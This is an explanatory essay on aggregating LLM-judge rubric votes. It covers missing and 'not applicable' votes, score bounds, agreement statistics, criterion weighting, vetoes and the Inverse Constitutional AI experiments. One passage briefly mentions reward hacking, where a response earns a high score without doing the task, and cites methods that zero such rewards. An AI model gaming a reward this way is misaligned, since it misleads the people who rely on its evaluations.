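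When skipping removes every positive criterion, the denominator in the formula is zero and Autorubric needs a separate rule. If at least one penalty remains and the response triggers none, the score is 1. If the judge skips every criterion, including the penalties, the score is 0. For example, a garbled response gets full marks if the judge can determine only that it contains no false reassurance, and zero if the judge cannot determine even that. The pharmacy could avoid both results by withholding a score unless the judge has assessed a minimum share of the positive weight.

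Autorubric handles an option marked "not applicable" in the same way as "cannot assess", so one setting applies to both. SKIP suits a criterion that does not apply. If the pharmacy wants to be cautious, FAIL may suit a criterion that the judge cannot assess because a leaflet is missing, but it would also lower the score of a response to an adult on a multiple-choice criterion about the child's weight. A pipeline that keeps the two answers separate can skip the weight criterion and still fail the leaflet criterion.

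### Worst-case bounds

Instead of guessing, the pharmacy can calculate how much the missing votes could matter. Suppose a judge answers on 75% of cases and passes 90% of those. The known passes are 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5% of all cases. If every unanswered case would have failed, the full pass rate is 67.5%. If every one would have passed, it is 67.5% plus 25%, or 92.5%. In general, with coverage $c$ and pass rate $p$ among the answered cases, the full pass rate lies between

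$$cp \quad\text{and}\quad cp + (1-c).$$

The distance between the bounds equals the share of missing cases. In the Inspect example, where two of four answers were graded and accuracy on those two was 50%, the bounds are 25% and 75%. Testing 100,000 responses instead of 100 does not bring the bounds closer together if the judge still refuses a quarter of them. An ordinary margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, so a narrow margin can give false confidence in a score with low coverage.

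Bounds can show that a ranking depends on how the pipeline treats unjudged cases. Suppose 75% of chatbot A's cases are judged and it passes 90% of those, while 95% of chatbot B's cases are judged and it passes 80% of those. A leads 90% to 80% if the pipeline drops unjudged cases, but B leads 76% to 67.5% if it counts them as failures. Depending on how many unjudged cases would pass, A's score could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5% and B's from 76% to 81%, so the votes alone are not enough to tell which is better. If B's unjudged cases would pass as often as its judged ones, A is better only if more than half of its own unjudged cases would pass.

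The range is often too wide to be useful, but more information can narrow it. If the pharmacy is confident that unanswered cases are no better than answered ones, the upper bound falls from 92.5% to 90%. Correct "not applicable" answers should be removed before the calculation, since no verdict is missing in those cases. If they make up 15 of the 25 percentage points, the bounds become 67.5/85 and 77.5/85, or 79.4% and 91.2%.

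Checking some of the unanswered cases by hand helps most. Suppose 250 of 1,000 cases are unanswered, and a pharmacist reviews a random 40 of them and passes 24, or 60%. Adding 60% of the unanswered 25% to the 67.5% of all cases that already passed gives an estimate of 82.5% for the whole set. The 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points, but the unanswered cases are only a quarter of the set, so the margin on the final estimate is about 4 points.

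A panel's verdict can also be settled despite a missing vote. If two of three judges pass a response and the other refuses, the third vote could not change the majority. If the two votes are split, the missing one would have decided the verdict. Only a split widens the bounds on the panel's pass rate, so a panel with many refusals may still have narrow bounds if its other judges usually agree.

For a single Autorubric score, FAIL gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from treating the missing positive criteria as met and the missing penalties as unmet. In the example with both votes missing, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.80 (16/20). All of these bounds hold only if the recorded votes are correct, so a judge's errors add further uncertainty.

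### Measuring agreement when votes are missing

Researchers often judge a panel's reliability by how well its members agree, and the usual measures handle missing votes differently. Cohen's kappa compares two judges on the cases both have labelled. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. It assumes that every case has the same number of labels, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains, so even one refusal violates the assumption.

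Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary. Baumartz and colleagues used it for student responses that had between two and five human raters each. Its formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within cases and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the same votes were shuffled among the cases. Alpha is read on the same scale as kappa. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two people label everything, but this is only approximately true. Kappa works out chance agreement from each judge's own proportions, whereas alpha pools them, so the two diverge when one judge is stricter than the other.

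To find $D_o$, the calculation pairs up the votes within each case and counts the pairs that disagree. Alpha leaves out missing votes when counting pairs (*Rating Roulette*, 2025). A case with more votes has more pairs, so the formula in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) divides each case's pairs by its number of judges minus one. This gives every vote equal influence. A case with only one vote has no pairs and drops out.

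Suppose three judges apply one criterion to five cases.

| Case | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | unmet |
| 2 | unmet | not applicable | met |
| 3 | met | met | met |
| 4 | unmet | unmet | not applicable |
| 5 | met | not applicable | not applicable |

If "not applicable" counts as a gap, case 5 drops out and ten votes remain, six "met" and four "unmet". With each pair counted in both directions, case 1 has four disagreeing pairs and case 2 has two. Dividing the first count by two and the second by one gives 2 for each case. Cases 3 and 4 have no disagreeing pairs, so $D_o$ is (2 + 2)/10, or 0.40. Two votes drawn at random from the ten would differ with probability 2 × 6 × 4/(10 × 9), or 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.53, or 0.25.

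If "not applicable" counts as a third label, all fifteen answers enter the calculation. The judges disagree about applicability in cases 2, 4 and 5, and alpha falls to 0.125. Adding five cases that all three judges mark "not applicable" raises it to 0.45. If "not applicable" answers are instead excluded as gaps, alpha stays at 0.25 because the new cases contain no votes. The rise to 0.45 reflects the judges' ability to recognise when the criterion is irrelevant, not any improvement in deciding whether a response meets it.

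A very common label can also lower alpha. Suppose two judges both answer "not applicable" on 98 of 100 cases, and on each of the other two, one judge says "met" and the other "not applicable". They agree 98% of the time, but alpha is slightly below zero, for the same reason that kappa was 0 on the chemistry criterion that nearly every student met. In safety evaluations, nearly every label on a criterion may likewise be "no", so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain percentage agreement beside alpha and kappa.

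Alpha can be calculated when votes are missing, but it does not correct for why they are missing. In the table, judge 3 casts the only dissenting vote in case 1. If judge 3 had refused that case, alpha with missing votes excluded would rise from 0.25 to 0.56. A panel therefore seems more reliable when its judges refuse the cases they would have disagreed about than when they vote on them.

Excluding "not applicable" answers from a score can leave out disagreements about whether a criterion applies. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations with reference labels. One criterion rates how specific the chatbot's advice is, with a "not applicable" option for questions that do not call for advice. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, chose "not applicable" for 16 conversations. It was the reference label for 9, and only 6 of these were among the judge's 16. Rao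 and Callison-Burch excluded all 19 conversations marked "not applicable" by the judge, the reference or both, and the judge matched the reference on 32 of the remaining 81, or 39.5%. Counting "not applicable" as a label would give 38 matches out of 100.

The two percentages are close only because the judge did about as badly on applicability as on the ratings. When a second annotator labelled half of the conversations, both annotators marked the same three as "not applicable", so excluding those removed three agreements and no disagreements. Excluding them is reasonable for this measure because Rao and Callison-Burch used a version of kappa that penalises large differences on a scale more than small ones, and "not applicable" has no position on a scale from vague to specific.

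But the 13 conversations where the judge and the reference disagreed about applicability still affect the scores. SKIP follows only the judge's answer, so in ten conversations it dropped a criterion that should have counted, and in three it counted one that should have been dropped. Agreement on applicability must be reported separately to make these errors visible. Rao and Callison-Burch report 87% raw agreement on applicability for the judge, with a kappa of 0.41.

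## How to weigh accurate but rarely applicable criteria

Even an accurate criterion has few chances to be useful if it applies to few cases. Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 pairs of responses, and its pharmacists have picked the better response in each. Under criterion X, the better response is the one that sends the user to emergency care. X applies to only 40 pairs and matches the pharmacists' choice in 38 of them. Under criterion Y, the better response is the one that is easier to read. Y applies to 800 pairs and matches the pharmacists' choice in 480. When they apply, X is right 95% of the time and Y only 60%, but Y has many more correct votes.

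### Strength and net correct votes

The Feedback Forensics toolkit ranks criteria by strength, using the formula

$$\text{strength} = \text{coverage} \times 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5).$$

Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a criterion that does no better than a coin toss scores 0. X's strength is 0.04 × 2 × 0.45 = 0.036, and Y's is 0.8 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.16.

Multiplying strength by the number of cases gives the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones. If a criterion has $n$ votes on $N$ cases and $k$ of them are correct, its coverage is $n/N$ and its accuracy is $k/n$, so

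$$N \times \frac{n}{N} \times 2\left(\frac{k}{n} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = 2k - n = k - (n - k).$$

This gives 38 − 2, or 36, for X and 480 − 320, or 160, for Y. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues rank criteria by this same difference, so both methods order the criteria the same way when given the same votes. But by default, *Inverse Constitutional AI* first discards every criterion that applies to less than 10% of the data, which excludes X because it applies to only 4%.

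Strength also indicates how accurate a criterion would be if used alone. If the pharmacy used one criterion and tossed a coin whenever it did not apply, its accuracy would be 50% plus half the criterion's strength, which is 51.8% with X and 58% with Y. Strength cannot exceed coverage, so X's strength could not be above 0.04 even if X were right every time it applied.

The same contrast appears in real votes. In 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' responses, Findeis and colleagues found that "is more offensive" applied to only 70. People chose the more offensive response in about 61 of those, giving a kappa of 0.74. "Has more structured formatting" applied to 7,082 comparisons and matched people's choices in about 62% of them. Offensiveness ranks first by kappa, but formatting has a far higher strength, at 0.17 against 0.005. Findeis and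 colleagues use strength by default because they expect most users to learn more about a dataset from widely relevant traits, but their toolkit can also rank by kappa. A developer worried about offensive chatbots would want the kappa ranking, since a strength of 0.005 looks like no effect.

### The same trade-off in rule learning

People who search databases for rules have long faced this choice. A rule might be that people with certain habits tend to gain weight. *Identifying the Leading Factors of Significant Weight Gains* (2021) defines a rule's support as the share of the dataset it covers, and its confidence as the share of covered cases in which the outcome occurs. Support corresponds to coverage and confidence to accuracy. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) describes how some methods also require a minimum support, which has the same effect as a coverage cutoff.

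Weighted relative accuracy multiplies a rule's support by the difference between its confidence and the overall rate of the outcome. If we replace confidence with a criterion's accuracy and the overall rate with 0.5, the result is half the criterion's strength.

Using the overall rate instead of a fixed 0.5 matters when the two answers are not equally common. If 90% of single responses are good and a judge marks every response "met", the strength formula gives 0.8 but weighted relative accuracy gives 0. The fixed 0.5 is therefore safe for pairs in shuffled order, but not for single responses.

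Other measures give coverage less influence. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (2020) describes a family of measures with an adjustable exponent on coverage. An exponent of 1 gives weighted relative accuracy, which ranks Y well above X, while an exponent of 0 ignores coverage and ranks X higher. With an exponent of 0.5, X scores 0.090 and Y scores 0.089. At that exponent, the measure is proportional to the usual test statistic for whether a criterion is more accurate than a coin toss, so the votes are about equally strong evidence that X is and that Y is.

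*Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (2022) instead proposes ranking by precision (another name for confidence) and using coverage only to break ties. This suits engineers looking for the cause of a failure, who need a reliable clue even if it explains few failures. This method would rank X above Y, but it would rank a criterion whose only vote was correct above both.

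### Log-odds weights

To decide what to do when X and Y disagree about a pair, the pharmacy needs to know how much evidence each vote provides, which none of these rankings shows.

Suppose the two responses, A and B, were equally likely to be better before any votes. A criterion with accuracy $p$ votes for A with probability $p$ if A is better, and with probability $1-p$ if B is better. Its vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If the criteria make independent errors, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Each vote should then have the weight

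$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the response with the larger total wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and show that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. A criterion that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

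X has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and Y has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. X should therefore decide every pair on which the two disagree, and it will be right in about 93% of those pairs. Eight independent criteria as accurate as Y would all have to vote against X to outweigh it.

The formula does not include coverage. When X does not apply, it adds nothing to the total, so its weight does not need to be reduced for rarity. This assumes that whether a criterion applies is unrelated to the right answer. Shuffling the responses largely ensures this for pairs. With single responses, a criterion about emergency care might apply mostly to difficult questions that chatbots often get wrong, in which case its applicability would be evidence that the response is wrong.

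The table compares four ways of using X and Y, assuming that Y applies to 32 of X's 40 pairs, that it is right on 60% of those, and that its errors are independent of X's. A coin toss settles ties and pairs without votes.

| Method | Expected correct, X's 40 pairs | Expected correct, all 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Y alone | 23 | 580 |
| Both, weighted by strength | 27 | 584 |
| Both, with equal votes | 32 | 589 |
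| Both, with log-odds weights | 38 | 595 |

Weighting votes by strength is worse than weighting them equally, because it penalises an accurate but rarely applicable criterion twice for its rarity. Such a criterion already affects few pairs, and its low strength then lets a stronger criterion overrule it on most of those.

Strength is more useful for explaining a dataset, and log-odds weights are more useful for choosing between two responses. Y explains the pharmacists' choices across the dataset better than X does, so a short summary should include Y first. But when the pharmacy is choosing between two responses to someone who has taken an overdose, it should follow X. Even for explaining a dataset, ranking criteria by strength can miss important patterns. Findeis and colleagues note that social and cultural biases often affect small parts of a dataset, and that finding them means looking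 beyond the top-ranked criteria to those that predict choices well in particular subsets.

### Snorkel and votes that abstain

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents a software system for a similar problem, labeling training data without paying people to read every item. Users write labeling functions, usually short programs that either vote for a label or abstain. For example, one function looks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease in a sentence, and abstains if the word is not there. Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and disagree, without using the correct labels. It models how often a function votes separately from how accurate it is, so an accurate function can have a large weight even if it usually abstains.

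Ratner and colleagues give an example with one accurate source that covers few items and one weak source that covers many. If both votes count equally, they tie whenever the sources disagree. Following the accurate source where it votes and the weak one elsewhere resolves the ties, but the labels are still only 60.3% accurate overall, which is hardly better than the weak source's and close to the pharmacy's 59.5%. Ratner and colleagues therefore also record how certain each label is, so that a model trained on the labels learns more from the reliable ones. If the pharmacy used its votes for training, it could likewise label a pair 95% certain when only X has voted and 60% certain when only Y has.

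Weights matter only when votes conflict. X and Y disagree on about 13 of the 1,000 pairs, so using log-odds weights instead of equal votes cannot change many verdicts. Ratner and colleagues show that weighting can help only a little when most items have few votes. The possible gain is also small when items have very many votes, because a simple majority is then nearly always right under assumptions like Condorcet's. The gain should be largest for numbers of votes in between. On radiology reports, which averaged 2.3 votes each, weighting raised label accuracy by 7.0 percentage points. Two other datasets both averaged 1.2 votes per item, but weighting added 2.8 points on one and 0.1 on the other, so the number of votes only roughly predicts the gain.

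### Accuracy from a few votes

A rare criterion's accuracy is harder to measure because it has fewer votes. With 38 correct out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for X's accuracy is about 83.5% to 98.6%, so its weight could be from 1.6 to 4.3. Y's interval is 56.6% to 63.3%, which gives weights from 0.26 to 0.55. X should still outweigh Y, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

A criterion that has cast only two or three votes may be highly accurate by luck. If 100 criteria each apply to two pairs and their votes are no better than coin tosses, about 25 of them will be right both times. A method that selects the most accurate criteria will then mostly select lucky ones. Clifford and colleagues report a result consistent with this. In one of their tests, DeepSeek v3.1 proposed and applied the criteria, and the median coverage of the 30 selected criteria was 0.4% of 520 training pairs, or about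 two pairs. Their average accuracy was 88.0% on the training pairs but 59.4% on new ones, and more than half of them applied to none of the 128 new pairs.

Findeis and colleagues found a similar drop between datasets. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 648 human preferences, a criterion favouring responses that ignore personal preferences was right on all three pairs it applied to. On two larger datasets, it was right 42.4% and 50.5% of the time. But each dataset had different voters and questions, so some of the drop could reflect the voters' tastes.

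A coverage cutoff removes many such criteria, but it tests the percentage of pairs on which a criterion votes, when it should test the number of votes. The same percentage can mean very different numbers of votes. In one experiment with 65 training pairs, the 10% cutoff would keep a criterion with seven votes, but in a dataset of 10,000 pairs it would discard one with 999. The cutoff also discards X, even though X's record is not luck. Coin tosses would match at least 38 of 40 choices less than once in a billion attempts.

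Clifford and colleagues use lower cutoffs, of 2% or 4%, in their refined version of the method. With their settings for DeepSeek, the software can discard a criterion for low coverage after trying it on more than 20 pairs. A criterion that applies to 4% of pairs has a 42% chance of applying to none of the first 21, in which case the software discards it. A minimum number of votes would be a better test, as long as the pharmacy collected enough pairs for rare criteria to reach that minimum.

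Coverage also depends on the judge's instructions. Clifford and colleagues tell the judge to answer "None" only if a criterion truly cannot apply to either response, and otherwise to choose the response that fits better. Suppose this led the judge to guess on 160 pairs where X is irrelevant, and half of the guesses were right. X would now have 118 correct votes out of 200. Its coverage would rise to 20%, above the 10% cutoff, and its strength would still be 0.036 because the right and wrong guesses cancel out. But its accuracy would fall to 59% and its log-odds weight from 2.94 to 0.36, less than Y's, even though its votes on overdoses would be as reliable as before.

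The log-odds formula also needs adjusting when votes are few. A criterion that was right on both of its two votes would get an infinite weight and overrule everything else. Berend and Kontorovich derive a safer weight for a criterion with $k$ correct votes out of $m$:

$$w = \ln\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}.$$

Here α and β act like imaginary correct and incorrect votes, representing what the pharmacy believed about the criterion's accuracy before testing it. With one of each, the criterion with two correct votes gets a weight of 1.10, X gets 2.56 and Y stays at about 0.40. If the pharmacy has tried many criteria and found most of them mediocre, it should be more sceptical and use larger values. With ten of each, X's weight falls to 1.39, still more than three times Y's.

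A simpler weight is accuracy minus one-half, which gives 0.45 for X and 0.10 for Y. It never becomes infinite, but it undervalues very accurate criteria. Berend and Kontorovich compared the options in simulations with five voters. The unadjusted log-odds weights began to outperform the simpler ones after about 13 test cases per voter in one simulation and about 60 in another. X's 40 votes fall between those figures. The adjusted weights did best throughout the second simulation, although that simulation drew the voters' accuracies from the distribution that the adjustment assumed.

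### Overlapping criteria

Log-odds weights add up correctly only if criteria make independent errors. Suppose the pharmacy's rubric contains eight versions of Y, such as "uses simpler words" and "has shorter sentences", and they always vote the same way. Their combined weight of 3.24 outweighs X, although they carry no more information than one criterion that is right 60% of the time. When they disagree with X, X is still right about 93% of the time.

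Ranking by strength encourages this kind of duplication, since a near-copy of a strong criterion is also strong. When Clifford and colleagues ranked refined criteria by net correct votes, five of the top ten were about giving specific or concrete examples or details, with slightly different exceptions. They preferred to add criteria one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the majority vote's accuracy on the training data. The resulting list was more varied but no more accurate on new data.

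The rule-learning algorithm CN2-SD addresses the same problem by giving less weight to cases that earlier rules already cover, so a near-copy of an earlier rule scores lower. The pharmacy could also merge similar criteria before counting votes, or estimate how strongly the criteria's errors are correlated and adjust the weights.

Overlap causes even larger errors when a system has to estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. Ratner and colleagues describe ten labeling functions, five of which always vote together and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the first group's accuracy at 100%, because its members always agree, and the second group's at 50%. Snorkel can look for such correlations and model them. A panel that estimates accuracy from agreement alone could similarly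 underestimate the accuracy of rare criteria if a group of similar broad criteria regularly outvoted them.

Criteria can also depend on one another without being duplicates. For example, a response might earn points for explaining a dose clearly even though the dose is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) notes that an ordinary weighted sum ignores these dependencies, and proposes a graph of the criteria so that the score on one can affect the credit for another.

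### Rare criteria that prevent serious harm

Strength counts every case equally. If a wrong choice on X's pairs does 4.5 times as much harm as a wrong choice on Y's, X's 36 net correct votes count as 162 and exceed Y's 160. The pharmacy could weight each case in the ranking to account for this. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026), a mathematical study that also uses rule learning, gives a version of weighted relative accuracy that includes case weights. It also warns that a positive score is not evidence of statistical significance. The same warning applies to a small positive strength.

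When the pharmacy decides a single case, the potential harm should affect how sure it needs to be that a response is safe, not its estimate of how likely the response is to be dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are dangerous, and a criterion correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous responses and 95% of the safe ones. It will flag 9 or 10 dangerous responses and about 50 safe ones, so a flagged response has only a 16% chance of being dangerous. If the pharmacy chose whichever answer was more likely, it would send every flagged response. But if sending a dangerous response is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one, it should hold back any response with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous, which includes all the flagged ones.

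A veto is a simpler way to get a similar result. The response fails if it violates the criterion, however well it does on everything else. Several training methods use vetoes because a weighted sum lets a response make up for a serious fault by earning points elsewhere:

- *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response violates any of its constraints against reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task well.
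- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups its criteria into dimensions and adds a failure clause to each, such as one against delaying urgent care. A response that triggers the clause gets no credit for that dimension but can still earn credit on the others.
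- *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for the safety of AI agents, gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict rule, and gives larger weights to high-impact actions.

The last two limit the damage to one dimension, so a response can still make up the points on the others. That may be too lenient for a lethal dose, but it also limits the harm from a judge's mistake. With a full veto, one wrong vote can fail a good response, and the risk grows with the number of vetoes. If ten independent vetoes each wrongly reject 5% of good responses, together they reject about 40%.

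A veto also needs a rule for missing votes. "Not applicable" has to count as a pass, or every response about hay fever would fail a criterion about overdoses. But if a refusal also counts as a pass, the veto won't block responses on the sensitive topics where judges tend to refuse, so the pharmacy should send refused cases to another judge or a pharmacist.

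## Experiments that rebuild human preferences from criterion votes

Suppose the pharmacists recorded which response they preferred in each of their 1,000 pairs, but not why. A language model can read some of the pairs and propose criteria that would explain the choices. A judge then applies each criterion to each pair and votes for response A, response B or "not applicable", and a combination rule turns the votes on each pair into one choice. The test is how often that choice matches the pharmacists' choice on pairs the model did not see when it proposed the criteria. Random guessing would match about half the time.

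This design is useful for comparing combination rules, because researchers can keep the criteria fixed and change only the rule.

### The five steps of Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses the list to give feedback on responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* works backwards, from the feedback to a list. Findeis and colleagues do this in five steps:

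1. A model reads one pair at a time, along with the human choice, and proposes criteria that could explain it.
2. Software groups criteria with similar meanings, since different pairs often lead to nearly identical proposals.
3. The software keeps one criterion from each group, picked at random.
4. A judge votes on every training pair with each remaining criterion, answering for several criteria in one request.
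5. The software drops criteria that don't help to recover the choices, applies the 10% coverage cutoff, and keeps the criteria with the most net correct votes, usually five.

The votes serve only to select the criteria. A judge makes each final choice by reading the finished list alongside two responses and picking one of the responses. The list has no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria.

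Findeis and colleagues first tried the method in 2024 on 30 artificial pairs built from three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 38% of the choices without any criteria and 87% with the criteria the method found. The method had derived those criteria from the same 30 pairs.

They then turned to human choices from AlpacaEval, using 65 pairs to find criteria and another 65 to test them.

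| Choices to recover | GPT-4o without criteria | GPT-4o with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Human choices, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so the criteria did not help it recover their original choices. Its 68.5% agreement with those choices is therefore no evidence that it followed the criteria. Reversing every choice tests this better. With criteria from the reversed training pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 26.9% to 66.4%, so the criteria must have changed many of its verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with the same lists, so criteria that work for one judge can fail with another.

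When Findeis and colleagues skipped the voting step, which tests and filters the criteria, and picked criteria at random, accuracy on the reversed choices fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. Keeping near-duplicate criteria raised accuracy to 70.0%, perhaps because repetition helped overcome the judge's own preferences. A rule that only counts votes would not benefit from repetition in this way.

The method can also describe how groups of people differ. PRISM is a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, with participants from many backgrounds. Participants born in one region liked the model Mistral 7B more than other participants did. The method derived criteria from 30 of their choices, and these criteria favoured conciseness. GPT-4o reproduced 77% of the 30 choices when given these criteria, 50% when given criteria from a second group, and 58% when given none. But the first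 group's criteria came from the same 30 choices, so part of their advantage may come from fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

### What annotators' choices reward

The Feedback Forensics toolkit compares each criterion's votes directly with the human choices, without combining them. Findeis and colleagues tested 40 traits this way, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They measured each trait's strength as coverage multiplied by agreement beyond chance. In 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, people most often rewarded structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). They tended to reject responses that were more concise (−0.09) or more evasive (−0.07).

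These results do not show that people care more about formatting than about facts. When two responses are both correct, there is no vote on factual correctness. The judge was also less reliable on facts. Two members of the research team labelled ten traits on 101 comparisons without seeing the judge's votes. Where both their combined labels and the judge found a trait relevant, the judge's pick matched theirs 95% of the time for verbosity but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. Its votes on factual correctness also tended to go to the longer, more formatted and more confident response. This could be because better responses have all of these qualities, or because the judge mistakes a polished response for a correct one.

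The results also depend on whose choices the researchers use. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled each pair. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's. A pipeline fitted to the non-experts would therefore reward length more than one fitted to the experts, even with the same responses and criteria.

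Comparing the votes with the source of each response, instead of with a human choice, measures how two models differ. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version was on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found that the Arena version was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). On this scale, 1 means the judge voted for the Arena version in every comparison. Verbosity is also among the traits Arena voters rewarded most.

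### Five ways to combine the votes

In June 2026, Clifford and colleagues compared rules for combining criterion votes on three datasets: AlpacaEval (520 training and 128 test pairs), Chatbot Arena and PRISM (800 training and 400 test pairs each). They used six models, all small or fairly old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. In each of the 18 pairings of model and dataset, the same model proposed the criteria, voted with them and acted as the final judge.

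The rules were as follows:

- A model judge reads the list of criteria and the two responses and picks one. It does not see the votes.
- A majority vote counts the votes for each response and ignores "not applicable".
- A priority vote follows a single criterion, whichever of the applicable ones was most accurate in training.
- A decision tree asks a series of questions about the votes, such as how criterion 4 voted, and each answer determines the next question. An algorithm learns the questions from the training pairs.
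- LightGBM, a widely used machine-learning program, adds up the results of many small trees.

The table gives average accuracy across the 18 setups. The original criteria come from the steps of *Inverse Constitutional AI*, and the refined ones from a new procedure that Clifford and colleagues call ICAI+.

| Rule | Original, training | Original, test | Refined, training | Refined, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
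| Model judge | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals on the test figures extend about two or three percentage points either way, so small differences between rules mean little.

With the original criteria, majority voting was the most accurate method on the training pairs, but its accuracy fell by almost nine points on new pairs. Clifford and colleagues had picked the 30 criteria that together gave the best majority vote in training, so some of the training accuracy was luck. The model judge's accuracy fell by only two points, because the training pairs affect its choices only by determining which criteria are on its list.

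The judge also has an advantage when few criteria apply. On average, each original criterion applied to about 17% of the test pairs, so 30 criteria cast about five votes per pair. Some pairs would have had fewer votes, or a tie. In a tie, the majority rule picks response A, which is no better than chance because the researchers balanced the order of the responses. A judge can instead use its own idea of quality. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the judge's accuracy comes from its own unstated preferences rather than the criteria.

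The judge and the majority vote made the same choice on 73.4% of test pairs. On the rest, exactly one of them was right, and the accuracy figures imply that it was the judge about 57% of the time. With refined criteria, the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs, and the judge was right in about 52% of their disagreements. A pharmacy that wanted to explain each verdict could use the majority vote with refined criteria and lose very little accuracy.

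Priority voting was slightly worse than majority voting with the original criteria and about two points worse with the refined ones. One likely reason is that a criterion can reach the top of the ranking after a few lucky votes. Another is that the refined criteria's training accuracies differed by only a few points in most setups, which gives little reason to let one criterion overrule several others. None of the five rules uses log-odds weights, but with criteria this similar in accuracy, the weights would be nearly equal and the result close to a majority vote. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to a case like the pharmacy's, where one criterion is right 95% of the time and another 60%.

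Decision trees did worst because they need many end points to reproduce a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that the minimum is $2^{(d-1)/2}$ for $d$ criteria, when $d$ is odd. A tree can safely answer "A" only after finding that more than half of the criteria voted for A, since otherwise the remaining criteria could all vote for B and make the answer wrong. Each end point therefore covers few of the possible combinations of votes, so the tree needs many of them. With 29 criteria, the minimum is 16,384 end points, far more than the 520 to 800 training pairs could support, whereas a priority vote needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to learn something like a priority vote, and with refined criteria the two made the same choice on 95.5% of test pairs. LightGBM can approximate counting by adding up many trees, which may be why it matched the majority vote.

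### How the refinement works

ICAI+ changes how the model finds criteria and leaves the voting as it was. A model proposes criteria from individual pairs, as before. The software then tries each one on up to 100 labelled training pairs and checks its record as the votes come in:

- It discards a criterion with coverage below 2% after more than 50 pairs or, for DeepSeek and most of the Gemini runs, below 4% after more than 20.
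- It discards a criterion with accuracy below 55% once it has more than four usable votes.
- If accuracy is between 55% and 65%, it shows the model some pairs that the criterion got right and some that it got wrong, and asks for a better version. The new version then has to pass the same tests.

For Gemini on AlpacaEval, the two accuracy thresholds were 60% and 70%. The process continues until 50 criteria have survived, and the software picks the final 30 from those.

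The accuracy test starts very early. A criterion that is right 65% of the time in the long run has a 24% chance of getting at most two of its first five votes right, and the software would then discard it. That risk is reasonable when the model can easily propose similar criteria, but it is more serious for a rare criterion about overdoses, which the model might not propose again.

Rewriting mostly adds conditions. One original criterion for AlpacaEval favoured responses with more specific hashtags. A refined one favoured responses that keep to numerical limits, unless this introduces errors or leaves out something important. Rewriting seems to help more than discarding weak criteria alone. When Clifford and colleagues held majority votes with ten criteria at a time, rewritten criteria did significantly better than those that had been kept without rewriting.

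### Why better criteria helped so little

Refinement improved the majority vote by 3.9 percentage points on average, with gains in 16 of the 18 setups. The model judge gained only 1.0 point and improved in 12 setups. Nearly all of the judge's gain came from AlpacaEval, where it averaged 3.1 points. It gained 0.2 points on Chatbot Arena and lost 0.4 on PRISM. AlpacaEval has only 128 test pairs, so 3.1 points is about four pairs per setup.

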